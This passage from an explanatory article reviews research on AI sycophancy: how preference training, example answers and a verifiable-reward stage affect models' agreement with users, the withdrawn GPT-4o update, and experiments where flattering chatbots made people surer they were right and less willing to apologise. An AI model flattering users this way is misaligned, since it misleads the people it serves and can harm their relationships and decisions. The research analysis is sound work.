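Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five. Averaged over all nine, it added 0.3 points. The base versions' scores are less reliable because those models often produced malformed answers that the researchers had to filter out.

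Yang and colleagues write that the models had at least 92% of their preference-trained scores before preference training began. The lowest ratio, Tülu 3's on the opinion test, understates the change because agreeing half the time is neutral on that test. Tülu 3's lean toward the user rose from 34.8 points above neutral to 42.0, an increase of about a fifth. Even with this rise, the largest in the table, most of the lean was there before preference training.

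A later stage mattered more than preference training for OLMo 3. Its developers trained it on tasks with answers that a program can check, and its score on the opinion test rose from 81.8% to 93.5%. This stage did not reward the model for pleasing anyone, which suggests that sycophancy can grow as a side effect of training for something else.

To see which training data might be responsible, the researchers measured how a model's internal activity differed between choosing the user's opinion and choosing the opposite one. They then checked how strongly each dataset produced the same pattern. Example answers and preference data produced it about equally strongly on average, but the models were trained on between 7 and 43 times as many example answers. In all three families, the answers that people or automated judges had preferred produced the pattern more strongly than the rejected ones.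 Preference data therefore seems to push models toward sycophancy, but the effect was too small or inconsistent to raise the test scores reliably.

Preference training may also have affected these models indirectly. Frontier models from large companies wrote a sizable portion of the example answers, and those models had been through preference training themselves. If a large model learned flattery from votes, a small model could pick it up from those answers before it saw any preference data. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure this influence because the large companies don't publish their training recipes.

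### What this means for developers chasing rank

The results weaken the simplest account, in which training on people's choices makes an honest model flatter them. They matter less for a laboratory that tunes for rank, because it can also use votes to choose among versions of a model. In Yang and colleagues' table, preference training changed scores by −5.8 to +7.2 points. A developer that tried several recipes could therefore produce some versions that flatter more than others, and private testing could favor those versions even if the recipes had no effect on average.

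The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew is also a counterexample from a much larger model. OpenAI partly blamed a thumbs-up reward that came from ChatGPT, not Arena, but the episode shows that changes late in training can make a widely used model noticeably more sycophantic. The small models in the study may respond to training differently.

If most sycophancy comes from example answers, a developer can reduce it by choosing those examples more carefully, without waiting for voters to change their tastes. Yang and colleagues argue that this puts more of the responsibility on developers than on users. The developer would still lose votes if voters prefer the more agreeable model, and two experiments seem at first to conflict on whether people do.

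### How much agreement people want

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, October 2025) reported two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, 804 people read about a quarrel posted on the Reddit forum that ELEPHANT also drew on. The forum's readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong. Participants then read an AI answer that either sided with the writer or agreed with the forum's readers. In the other experiment, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot. Half had a chatbot that endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, and half had one that did so less often.

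Participants with the sycophantic chatbot were surer that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were more inclined to use it again. They may have been less willing to repair the relationship because the sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person less often.

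Participants rated only one chatbot each, so the experiment allows only a rough estimate of how they would vote in a battle. In the live chats, the sycophantic chatbot scored 0.46 points higher on quality, and the precision of that difference implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If ratings follow a bell curve, someone who saw both answers would rate the sycophantic one higher about 59% of the time. That is between the 55% and 62% implied by Bhattacharjee and colleagues' Arena data, although those figures measure somewhat different things.

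The result in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) points the other way. Two economists had about 1,500 Americans make decisions such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger, and how much tax somebody owed. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Before making the final decision, they talked to no AI, to one that imitated ordinary chatbots, or to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. About the same decisions, 62% of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic one.

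Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. They were also somewhat less likely to choose it for a later conversation, though this result was only weakly significant (p < 0.10). The researchers put this choice into effect for a randomly chosen 1% of participants.

The experiments can both be right because they compared different levels of sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred roughly the level in commercial models to a lower one, and the economists found that people preferred it to a higher one. Both results would follow if people like a certain amount of agreement and are put off by much less or much more.

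We can roughly estimate that amount by assuming that people's liking for a chatbot falls off equally on both sides of an ideal share of supporting considerations. Because participants preferred 62% to 77%, the ideal must be below the midpoint, about 70%. Cheng and colleagues did not measure their chatbots this way, but suppose their less sycophantic one was even-handed, at 50%. Since people preferred the commercial level of 62%, the ideal would be above 56%, the midpoint between the two. Commercial models would then be close to what people like best.

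The subject matter could also explain the difference. Cheng and colleagues asked people about their own quarrels, where being told they were right is pleasant in itself. The economists often paid participants for good decisions, so bad advice could cost them money. Arena voters also favored agreement more strongly on moral and personal questions than on factual ones. To separate the two explanations, researchers could have people discuss the same quarrels with chatbots at all three levels of sycophancy. If the level of sycophancy explains the difference, the most sycophantic chatbot should lose there too.

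The experiments also differ on harm, partly because they used different comparisons. Compared with having no AI, talking to the ordinary chatbot in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* moved people's choices 0.22 standard deviations away from their initial leaning and made their answers to objective questions more accurate. Of 249 researchers the economists surveyed, 82% had expected it to push people further toward their leaning. The more sycophantic version had no clear effect on choices either way. Cheng and colleagues had no group without AI, so their results show that a sycophantic chatbot gave worse advice than a franker one, but not that people would have been better off without a chatbot. A mildly flattering model can therefore be more useful than no AI and still be worse than a franker model its developer could have built.

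### Sycophancy and rank

No published study seems to have compared sycophancy scores with Arena scores across a large number of models, though some of the data exist. The economists sent 60 standard opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and measured how one-sided the replies were. They found no clear trend toward more sycophancy in newer models, whereas a rise would be expected if competition for votes had been steadily pushing developers toward flattery. However, the messages were about economic decisions, not personal conflicts or false beliefs.

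Anyone could compare those 54 scores with Arena scores. A correlation above about 0.27 would be unlikely to arise by chance, whereas the ten models in Huang and colleagues' experiment would need a much higher one. It would still be hard to interpret, because newer and more capable models rank higher for many reasons. A correlation near zero would also be inconclusive. If most models already agree with users about as much as voters like, small differences between them would hardly affect their ranks, but a developer that made its model much franker could still lose votes.

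The most direct evidence would come from testing two versions of one model, identical except in how readily they correct users, against the same competing models. A developer can already run this comparison on Arena with private variants, but Arena shows the results only to the developer.
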